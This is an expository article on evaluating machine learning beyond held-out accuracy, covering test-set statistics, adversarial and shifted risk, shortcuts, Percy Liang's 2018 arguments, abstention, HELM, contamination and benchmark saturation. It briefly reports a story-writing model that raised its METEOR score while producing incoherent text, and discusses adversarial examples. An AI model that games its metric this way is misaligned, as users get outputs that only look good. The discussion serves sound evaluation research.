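# Evaluating machine learning beyond held-out accuracy: harder test data, robustness to attack, and extrapolation

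## What does accuracy on a held-out test set measure?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. This rule, called a model, takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an answer. The usual way to judge a model is to keep some examples out of training (the held-out test set) and measure its accuracy, the share of those examples it answers correctly. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in a February 2018 talk that researchers should also test models on harder data, under attack, and on problems outside the range of their training. His proposals make sense only once it is clear what held-out accuracy measures.

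### The train-test procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to read handwritten digits. She collects 70,000 images of digits and gives each a label, which is the right answer for that image. She splits the images at random into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels on the training images. She then runs the trained model on the 10,000 test images and counts its mistakes. She doesn't score it on the training images because a model that had only memorised them would get every one right.

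These are the sizes of the most common version of MNIST, a set of digit images from 1998, but the procedure is older. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces it to 1,800 characters that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned at Bell Labs in 1959, consisting of the 26 capital letters and ten digits as written by 50 people. Highleyman sent the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who trained a recogniser on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, possibly the first train-test split. It got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then got 41.7% wrong using the same split, which made the two figures comparable.

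A benchmark formalizes that kind of comparison. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give it four parts: a learning problem that defines what the model should predict, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a leaderboard, which is a public table that ranks models by their scores. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, made benchmarks a norm in the late 1980s, after researchers had spent two decades promising it machine translation and machine vision and delivering neither. The rules govern testing and leave model builders almost entirely free in how they train: "Anything goes on the training set", as Hardt (2025) puts it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

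### Risk, and why the test score estimates it

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $f$ for the model. Let $P$ be the distribution that examples come from, that is, a description of how often each pair $(x, y)$ turns up. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each answer; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss on a fresh example:

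$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of a mistake, and accuracy is one minus that. Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ directly, since nobody has $P$ written down. What one can compute is the average loss on $n$ test examples:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

If the model is fixed before the test examples are drawn, and each example is a random draw from $P$, then every term in the sum has expected value $R_P(f)$, and so does the average of the $n$ terms. The test error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk. It may be too high or too low on a given test set, but it is not systematically either. The argument fails for training examples because the training algorithm chose $f$ to fit them, so the error on them tends to be too low.

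A test score is right on average but varies from one test set to the next, so it needs an interval. Each test item is in effect a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability $a$, the true accuracy, so the standard error of a score over $n$ items is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 items correctly, using the observed 0.95 in place of $a$ gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000} \approx 0.0069$. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$.

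Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious figure because it assumes nothing about the true accuracy $a$. The chance that the score misses $a$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 points, which makes the interval three times as wide as the earlier one.

The coin-toss interval relies on a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, its observed error and standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is known exactly. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead for tests of large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it). The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20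 runs from about 84% to 100%. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading language and vision conferences and found that most reported scores without error bars.

Whether this interval is the right one depends on which accuracy is being estimated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the 1,000 items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. The plus or minus 1.4 points applies to generalized accuracy, which is nearly always what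 people mean when they quote a score.

Even a perfect estimate of risk does not show how a model's errors are distributed, because risk is an average. A model with 95% accuracy may have the same error rate on all kinds of input, or it may score 97% on nine tenths of the inputs and 77% on the remaining tenth.

### What the guarantee depends on

The derivation above assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the test set played no part in choosing the model. Either assumption can fail without any sign of it in the score.

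This sampling condition is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that under this assumption, all training and test examples come from the same source, and no example influences which others appear. In the original government data behind MNIST, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits. MNIST satisfies the assumption only because its creators pooled the two groups' digits and split the pool again. A score on MNIST therefore estimates how well a model reads digits from that mixture, not how well a model trained on the employees' digits reads the students' digits. That second question is about distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is tested or used on.

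Test examples can also fail to be independent. Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 360 characters, and if these were independent, Chow's error rate of 41.7% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But one person's letters resemble one another, so a recogniser that handles slanted handwriting poorly will probably misread many characters from a writer whose letters slant. The uncertainty is therefore closer to that of a sample of ten people.

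The condition on choosing the model is harder to keep, because people use test scores to improve their models. Suppose 1,000 models answer 1,000 two-choice items by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will score about 55% on the test set. If every model that scored above 50% then votes on each item, the combined model scores about 71% on those 1,000 items, though its accuracy on new items is still 50%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the general rates. For $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ test items, the largest error in any model's score grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, which is slow enough that a reasonably large test set can evaluate a great many models. When people choose models in light of earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, and the guarantee is no longer useful after about as many rounds as there are test items. This is the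 worst case, in which the procedure is designed to exploit the test set, and the error in ordinary research may be much smaller.

The defence is to hide the test data. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, ranks entrants on one secret test set while the contest is open and picks the winner on another that nobody has used before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that on 27 July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. Hiding the data also guards against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, which breaks the same condition more directly.

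### Three kinds of risk

If both conditions hold and the test set is very large, the score estimates $R_P(f)$ very closely, but someone deploying the model may want a different quantity.

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$ | Ordinary inputs from the same source as the training data |
| Worst-case risk | $R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)]$ | The same inputs after an attacker has altered each one within an allowed set $A(x)$ |
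| Shifted risk | $R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$ | Inputs from a different distribution $Q$ |

In the worst-case formula, the examples still come from $P$, but an attacker sees each one and replaces $x$ with the $x'$ in $A(x)$ that causes the highest loss. The set $A(x)$ might contain every image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than some small amount. The correct answer must be the same for every input in the set, because if an attacker turns a 3 into a genuine 8, a model that answers 8 is not wrong. If $A(x)$ includes $x$ itself, worst-case risk is never lower than average risk. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker could also find one input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, which the formula leaves out.

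Shifted risk can be lower or higher than average risk, since $Q$ may be easier or harder than $P$. It rises as $Q$ puts more weight on the inputs that the model gets wrong. If no kind of example is more than $c$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, then $R_Q(f)$ is at most $c$ times $R_P(f)$. For a model with 1% error and a $c$ of 3, shifted risk is therefore at most 3%. Without a limit on $c$, it can reach 100%, because $Q$ could consist entirely of the 1% of inputs on which the model fails. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017) raises this possibility for a model with 1% error, with adversaries shifting the inputs towards those it gets wrong.

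### A classifier that passes the test and fails elsewhere

A toy example shows the gap between the three quantities. It adapts the construction in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), with numbers and a setting chosen for simplicity. The task is to tell cows ($y = +1$) from camels ($y = -1$), with equal numbers of each. The model receives 101 measurements per photograph. One describes the animal's shape and equals $y$ in 95% of photographs and $-y$ in the rest. Each of the other 100 measures how green one patch of the background is. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so each of these measurements is weakly related to the label. It is normally distributed with mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches $y$ only about 62% of the time.

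The mean of 100 independent patches still centres on $0.3y$, but its standard deviation is only 0.1. It has the wrong sign only if it falls on the other side of zero, which is three standard deviations from the centre. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever this mean is positive is therefore wrong on about 0.13% of photographs, while one that uses only shape is wrong on 5%. The background classifier will score higher on any held-out test set of reasonable size.

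Suppose an attacker can change every measurement by up to 0.6, which is less than the ordinary variation in a single patch. Shifting all the patches by that much in the wrong direction moves their average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and the background classifier then errs on 99.87% of photographs. The shape measurement is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.6 cannot flip its sign. Photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows give a shifted distribution $Q$, in which the patches centre on $-0.3y$ without an attacker.

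| Classifier | Average risk under $P$ | Worst-case risk | Risk under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.13% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| Shape only | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A classifier that combined background and shape would also be vulnerable. After the attack, a cow's background looks exactly like a genuine camel's, and only the shape still indicates "cow". Some genuine camels also have a cow-like shape, though this is 19 times rarer among camels than among cows (5% against 95%). To answer "cow" on the attacked photographs, a classifier must also answer "cow" on those rare camels, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. As a result, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, the figure that *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) gives for the same construction. This limit follows from how the example is constructed,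 and other tasks need not have it.

### Shortcuts

The green background is a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model predict the right answer in a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the notation above, a model that relies on a shortcut has low $R_P$ and high $R_Q$ for some $Q$ on which the intended ability would still give the right answer. If the photographs under $Q$ were too dark for anyone to see the animal, a high error rate would not be evidence of a shortcut.

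Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind well, but failed when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions rather than their appearance. Adding more test pictures from the original source would not have exposed this, since the shapes would still be in their usual corners. A million such pictures would only narrow the interval around a score of 95% to about 0.04 percentage points either side.

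## Why did Percy Liang argue that the train-test paradigm was not enough?

Liang objected to what the standard train-test evaluation rewards, which a larger test set would not change. He made the argument in an invited talk, "How Should We Evaluate Machine Learning for AI?", at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in New Orleans on 7 February 2018. In the published abstract, he credited machine learning with driving progress in AI but argued that its standard test encourages behaviour that is good only on average. He wrote that the test also fails to ensure robustness, as shown by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err without changing the correct answer. He added that it breaks down for tasks such as dialogue, which are interactive or have no correct answer.

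### The talk in New Orleans

At least two people in the audience published notes on the talk. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, organized it under three headings: "Harder Data", "Robustness Against Attacks" and "Models That Extrapolate". According to Dibia (2018), in *A HCI Researcher’s Summary on AAAI 2018 Conference!*, Liang began with the mistakes that successful models make and people do not. If a network misclassifies a stop sign that looks normal to a driver, it may have learned the wrong thing about stop signs.

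One response was to make tests harder. Dibia recorded a reference to the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who in 2013 had asked for tests that a program could not pass with simple tricks. Dibia also recorded an example in the style of Levesque's Winograd schemas, in which a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the bottom. A reader knows that "it" is the dog, and that "it" would be the cat if "bottom" were changed to "top". Only one word differs between the two versions, so counting which words go together is little help. By Dibia's account, Liang also argued that if the training and test sets have the same distribution, nobody can be sure that a network has learned anything deep.

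Some lines in Dibia's notes repeat the abstracts of papers by Liang's group almost word for word, including the scores of reading-comprehension models under attack and a description of a certified defence. These lines are good evidence of what the group had published, but they don't show that Liang gave those figures in his talk. Dialogue has no heading in Abel's notes and is missing from Dibia's, so the talk's abstract is the only record that it was part of the argument.

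### How a 1% error rate turns into a failure

Liang had already criticized the reliance on averages in *Alternative Specifications*, slides prepared with colleagues for a workshop of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that funds AI safety research. The title page is dated 5 January 2016, but the slides present work from two conferences later that year, so the workshop was probably in January 2017.

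Liang's slides define a specification as what a learning method receives and what it must deliver. In the standard specification, the method receives training data and must deliver a model with low expected test error. Liang used the earlier example of a model with a 1% error rate to ask whether that is enough. "Agents maximize, adversaries minimize", he wrote, and either could lead the system into the 1% of cases where it errs.

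The adversary's half is simple to work out. Suppose an attacker submits inputs at random, and each has a 1% chance of causing an error. The chance that the model handles 100 of them correctly is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the attacker finds at least one failure with a probability of about 63%. After 299 tries the probability is 95%. For any error rate $\varepsilon$ and $n$ tries it is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

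and when $\varepsilon$ is small and $n = 1/\varepsilon$, this is always close to $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the attacker's work from 100 tries to 1,000, which is no obstacle to a script. The attacker does need some way to recognise an error, but random guessing is a crude way to search, and someone who knows how the model works can usually do much better.

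A model's rare errors can cause an agent to fail even without an attacker. For example, a planning program might use a model to score 1,000 possible plans and then carry out the plan with the highest score. If the model scores 990 plans correctly but gives 10 worthless ones scores far above the rest, it is right about 99% of the plans, but the program will still pick a worthless one, because choosing the highest score also favors plans that the model overestimates.

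Both halves of the argument depend on someone or something choosing the inputs. A machine that reads postcodes mostly handles letters from people with no reason to fool it, and a 1% error rate means that about one letter in a hundred goes to the wrong place. Almost every system makes some errors, so the argument can't rest on requiring a model that makes none. It depends on which inputs the adversary can reach, which is why research on attacks has to specify a threat model.

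Average accuracy is also a problem for users when nobody is attacking the system. In an interview with the institute, Liang called it "not a good interface for AI safety" and asked what anyone is supposed to do with a system that is 80% reliable (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). (The page is dated 2016, but the interview mentions events from the end of 2017.) Users of such a system know that one answer in five is wrong, but not which one. If someone asks how many painkillers to take, Liang would rather have the system reply "I don't know."

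### Answering "don't know"

One of the two alternative specifications in the slides is selective prediction, which requires the method to produce a model that gives either the correct answer or "don't know". Liang's student Fereshte Khani worked on a version called unanimous prediction, for programs that translate questions into formal queries that a database can execute.

The method treats a question as a collection of words and its translation as a collection of symbols. A mapping $M$ lists which symbols each word contributes. If the matrix $S$ holds the word counts of the training questions and $T$ the symbol counts of their translations, then the mappings that fit all the training data are

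$$C = \{M \ge 0 : SM = T\}.$$

The program answers a new question only if every mapping in $C$ gives the same translation. The crucial assumption is that some mapping makes no errors. That mapping fits the training data, so it is in $C$. If all the mappings in $C$ agree, they agree with the error-free one, so the answer is right.

For example, suppose the training data pairs "capital of Texas" with the symbols CAPITAL and TX, and "population of Utah" with POPULATION and UT. The natural mapping connects "capital" to CAPITAL and "Texas" to TX, but a mapping with those two swapped fits the data equally well. For "capital of Utah", the natural mapping gives CAPITAL and UT while the swapped one gives TX and UT, so the program answers "don't know". Adding a third example, "population of Texas" with POPULATION and TX, rules out the swap, because "Texas" then appears in two questions whose translations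 share only TX. The one mapping left in $C$ translates "capital of Utah" correctly, although that question was never in the training data.

Checking every mapping in $C$ would take too long, so the researchers pick two at random and answer only if those two agree. This works because a translation is a linear function of the mapping. If the members of $C$ disagree about a question, the mappings that give any one translation form a thin slice of $C$, like a line across a square. Two random mappings will almost never fall on the same slice, so they will almost always disagree.

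Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography, using 800 for training and 280 for testing. According to Kumar, they showed that 100% precision is possible under their modelling assumptions, meaning that every answer the program gives is right, and the method also worked in practice on this data. Precision has to be considered together with coverage, the share of questions the program answers, because a program that always answered "don't know" would never make a mistake.

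This guarantee holds however often each question turns up, unlike the guarantee behind a held-out test. An adversary who searches for the worst inputs can provoke any number of "don't know" replies but no wrong answers. This addresses the 1% argument, but it relies on an assumption that is often false. A single wrong label in the training data could remove the true mapping from $C$, and most tasks in language or vision have no simple mapping that is right every time.

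### Estimating accuracy without labels

The other specification, unsupervised risk estimation, removes the labels from the test. The method receives a model and a set of unlabelled examples, and must estimate the model's accuracy on them. A company could then check a model on the inputs its customers send without paying anyone to label them.

Jacob Steinhardt, another of Liang's students, showed that this is possible if each input has three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the correct answer is known. If predictions from the three views agree, the error is probably low, and if they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

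With two possible answers, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose three classifiers each see one view and are equally likely to err in either direction. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$, and let $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two classifiers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals $c_i c_j$. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the unlabelled inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

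$$c_1^2 = \frac{c_1c_2 \times c_1c_3}{c_2c_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so $c_1 = 0.8$ and classifier 1 is 90% accurate. The others come out at 80% and 70%.

For $k$ possible answers, the method in the slides multiplies the scores from all three views, averages the products over the unlabelled data and arranges the averages in a three-dimensional array. Factoring this array recovers the average score that each view gives each answer, for each possible correct answer. The risk can be calculated from these average scores, provided that the loss splits into one term for each view and a term that does not involve the label.

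The equation above has another solution, $c_1 = -0.8$, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so researchers have to assume that the classifiers do better than chance. That assumption can fail, as it does with the cow and camel photographs from earlier. If 99 of the background patches are divided into three groups of 33, each group alone is right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, and any two groups agree about 92% of the time. With cows on beaches and camels in meadows, each group is right only about 4% of the time, but any two still agree about 92% of the time. The method would give an estimate of 96% accuracy in both cases. It can therefore miss the kind of shift that makes labels most necessary, even though the three views remain independent in the required sense. Liang ended the slides by asking whether researchers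 could weaken the assumptions.

### Tasks with no correct answer

Neither specification helps with dialogue, because both assume that a correct answer exists. Test error compares the model's answer $f(x)$ with the correct answer $y$, but a question such as "How was your weekend?" has thousands of good replies, and a dataset usually records one.

Researchers often work around this by measuring how closely a model's text matches a human-written reference. Ana Marasović described how this method can fail in The Gradient's *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* (2018). Wang and colleagues trained a program to write stories about pictures and rewarded it for high scores on one such measure, METEOR. The scores rose, but one output with an average score of 40.2 began "We had a great time to have a lot of the." When the researchers used two similar measures, BLEU and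 CIDEr, many relevant and coherent stories scored close to zero.

Kishore Papineni, one of BLEU's creators, said at a June 2018 conference that he and his colleagues had never meant it to replace human judgement, according to Sebastian Ruder's *Highlights of NAACL-HLT 2018* (AYLIEN, 2018). They had designed it for averages over a whole collection of translations, where errors on single sentences would cancel out.

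Interaction causes a separate difficulty because the distribution of inputs depends on the model, so there is no fixed $P$ from which to draw a test set. In a recorded conversation, each remark by the user responds to what the other speaker said. If a model would have said something else, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ruder's report gives an example from Mari Ostendorf's team, which built the chatbot that won the first Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition, and drew lessons from 10 million conversations. When the chatbot didn't understand a remark, asking the user to repeat it often didn't help, and changing the subject was often better. A single transcript could not have shown this, because it contains the user's reaction to only one of the two moves.

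### Tasks, not datasets

On 5 June 2018, four months after the AAAI talk, Liang spoke at a workshop on generalisation at the conference Ruder was reporting on. He argued that if the training and test distributions are similar, "any expressive model with enough data will do the job", whereas extrapolation requires a more "correct" model.

In the GeoQuery example, the natural mapping and the swapped one both answer the two training questions perfectly, and both would get the same questions right on a test. They differ only on a question that combines the words in a new way. If the training set is large, held-out data from the same source contains few such questions, because most test inputs closely resemble training inputs. A model can therefore do well on the test whether or not it has learned the underlying rule.

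Liang turned this into a challenge to the field. In Marasović's version, every paper should include a test on a novel distribution or a novel task "together with evaluation on held-out test sets", because "our goal is to solve tasks, not datasets". Ruder's version, which may be a paraphrase, leaves out the held-out sets, but Marasović's wording means that Liang wanted to add a test rather than replace the existing one.

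Marasović gave two examples of models used for a task they were not trained on. Li and colleagues trained a model only to recognise an attribute of a sentence, such as whether a review is positive, and then used it to rewrite sentences with the opposite attribute. NeuroSAT learned to solve logic problems after training only to predict whether a solution exists. Both models had strong assumptions built in. Li and colleagues, for example, assumed that a few distinctive phrases carry the attribute, which is often true of reviews. The models therefore succeeded partly because their designers had supplied knowledge that the data did not contain. Liang probably would not have objected, since he wanted tests that reward people for building in the right assumptions.

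Some other participants worried that low scores on stress tests would discourage researchers and reduce funding. Liang suggested sorting examples by difficulty and checking that a model can solve the easy ones before expecting it to solve the hard ones. Devi Parikh, who studies programs that answer questions about images, replied that this suits only some tasks. With images, it is not clear which questions a model must be able to answer before it can answer others, and researchers might define "hard" as whatever current models get wrong.

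Liang applied the same criticism to his own group's work. SQuAD, their reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a passage from the paragraph. Liang said in a 36Kr interview, *斯坦福大学计算机系教授:很多机器学习的应用涉及生命安全,非同儿戏* (2018), that SQuAD "has reached its limit" because several systems had passed the human score. He and Robin Jia had shown that adversarial examples could still fool such systems easily, and he concluded that the systems did not understand language at a deep level. His group was about to release SQuAD 2.0, with 50,000 more questions that look answerable but are not. An ordinary benchmark would then test whether systems can answer "don't know", although a high score on it would not provide the guarantee that unanimous prediction does.

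He was more cautious about robustness as a goal. In the same interview he said that the term was vague, that people disagreed about its meaning, and that researchers still had to formalise it before they could measure progress. He thought machine learning was still in a "prototype" phase. In graduate school he had cared mostly about algorithms, but looking at the errors that systems made led him to realise that a fixed dataset sometimes makes it impossible to get the answer right.

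That is why Liang also looked for richer kinds of training. In the abstract of *Adversaries, Extrapolation, and Language*, an undated talk at MIT, he proposed letting people teach models through language. A person might explain in a sentence why an example deserves its label, and a program would turn the explanation into a rule that labels many more examples. He described this work as "far from being a complete solution".

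### HELM and undisclosed training data

Later language models could attempt almost any task in text, which made a single accuracy figure even less informative. In 2022 Liang's group at Stanford released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which runs many models on a common set of tasks and reports several measures for each, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, toxicity, efficiency and calibration. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. It is a weaker safeguard than letting a model answer "don't know", because a well-calibrated model still makes mistakes, but users can see which answers deserve less trust.

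HELM gives the 2018 argument a more practical form, since a model that leads on accuracy may do worse on another measure. It doesn't determine how much each measure should count, so a hospital and a search engine could reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

Liang later discussed these problems on a podcast by the investment firm Redpoint, after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. A machine-written summary of the interview on TubeGraph misspells the name of one of his benchmarks, so it is a better guide to his topics than to his exact words. According to the summary, he said that simply splitting data into training and test sets used to be enough, and that a major problem now is train-test overlap, another name for contamination. Companies often refuse to disclose what they trained on, so outsiders cannot tell whether a high score comes from ability or from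 memory. Liang has called on developers to report the overlap.

In 2018, Liang could say that a test set was too similar to the training set because researchers had access to both. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can check whether a supposedly novel test is new to a given model, which makes his proposal to test on new distributions harder to carry out.

The summary also describes AutoBencher, a system from Liang's group in which one language model writes test questions for another. The first model has information that the second lacks, so it can write questions that it could not answer without that information. To make grading less subjective, Liang recommended rubrics like those teachers use for exams. His group's cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, consists of competition problems and rates their difficulty by how long human teams took to solve them. The hardest took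 more than 24 hours, and the models of the time could solve only problems that a human team had first solved within about 11 minutes.

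## When is a benchmark saturated, and what can still be learned from it?

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so high or so close together that it no longer separates the best models. A test can still rank models that score above humans, as long as the gaps between their scores are larger than the noise. Liang used a different criterion when he said that SQuAD had reached its limit because several systems had passed the human score.

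### Comparing two scores

Suppose an older model answers 95% of 500 items correctly and a newer one answers 96%. Each score has its own standard error. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n}},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. Here it comes to about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap itself. Two equally good models would differ by a point or more about 45% of the time. If the scores were 50% and 60%, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the gap about three times as large. Equally good models would produce a gap like that about once in 700 comparisons.

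As accuracy approaches 100%, sampling noise shrinks, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. Cutting the error rate by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, raises accuracy by only one point, and a test would need about 3,300 items for that gain to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

The formula treats the models as if each had taken a different test. In practice they answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, and an item that both models miss contributes nothing to the difference between them. Only the items that exactly one model gets right matter. If the newer model alone is right on $b$ items and the older model alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

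$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If an older model scores 94% on 500 items and a newer one scores 96%, the strength of the evidence for a real difference depends on how many items they disagree on. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 48 items, and the newer model will win about 29 of them. The standard error is then 1.4 points, as the first formula gives, and the two-point gap could easily be luck. But if they disagree on only 14 items and the newer model wins 12, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the gap is 2.7 standard errors. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a result at least that lopsided only 1.3% of the time.

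On a 500-item test, the gap between 95% and 96% is five items, which is too few to be statistically significant even when the models are compared item by item. The evidence for the newer model is strongest if it solves everything the older one solved and five items more. But if the two models were equally good, five differences would all favor the same model about 6% of the time (1 in 16), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

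### Measuring saturation in 60 benchmarks

Leaderboards usually publish totals rather than item-by-item results, so a survey of many benchmarks has to rely on the first formula. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used a version of it on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark allows. They call it stagnant if the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, because a better kind of model might spread the scores out again.

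Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

The saturation measure is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. When they calculate the standard error, they replace the number of items $n$ with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

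That replacement greatly changes the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Treating the 500 items as about 22 gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, which is very high. Using all 500 gives a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which counts as low, even though the one-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is still only 1.4 standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for every benchmark, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

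The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark also gets a high value when models' scores are bunched at a middling level. LiveBench, whose questions are regularly updated to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. Under the study's definition, that looks more like stagnation than saturation.

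To choose the 60 benchmarks, the researchers read 61 reports that AI developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept those that were widely used and had clear scoring and current leaderboards, and added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation.

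| Property | Benchmarks compared | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 24 months; over 60 months | 42.9% of the younger group saturated, 54.5% of the older |
| Test size | All 60 | Less saturation in larger tests |
| Expert authorship | Experts; crowd workers or programs | Less saturation at similar ages |
| Hidden test data | 4 private; 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 31 open-ended; 28 closed | No clear difference |
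| Languages | 16 multilingual; 44 English only | Less saturation in multilingual tests, which were also younger |
| Question templates | 14 with; 46 without | No significant difference |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age and test size are the most consistent predictors of saturation. The age trend is not statistically significant on its own, though it holds up better in a regression that includes all the properties. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers $S$ even if the scores don't change. Making a test larger is still useful, since it helps separate models with similar scores, but the size effect is not an independent finding about which tests last.

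The finding about hidden data rests on four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy is useless. It is consistent with the fact that hiding the questions stops models from memorising them but doesn't stop models from improving. The result for expert authorship is more encouraging, although the paper warns that benchmark age still confounds the comparison. The paper's recommendations include larger and harder tests, regular updates, published error margins, and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

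### When the answer key is wrong

A saturation index cannot show why scores have bunched together. The models may have mastered the skill, in which case the benchmark has served its purpose. But errors in the answer key can also limit all the models' scores. If correct answers are marked wrong on a share $w$ of the items, a perfect model scores $1-w$.

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability from 2023, shows how hard such errors are to remove. A model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must repair the code. The repair must pass two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

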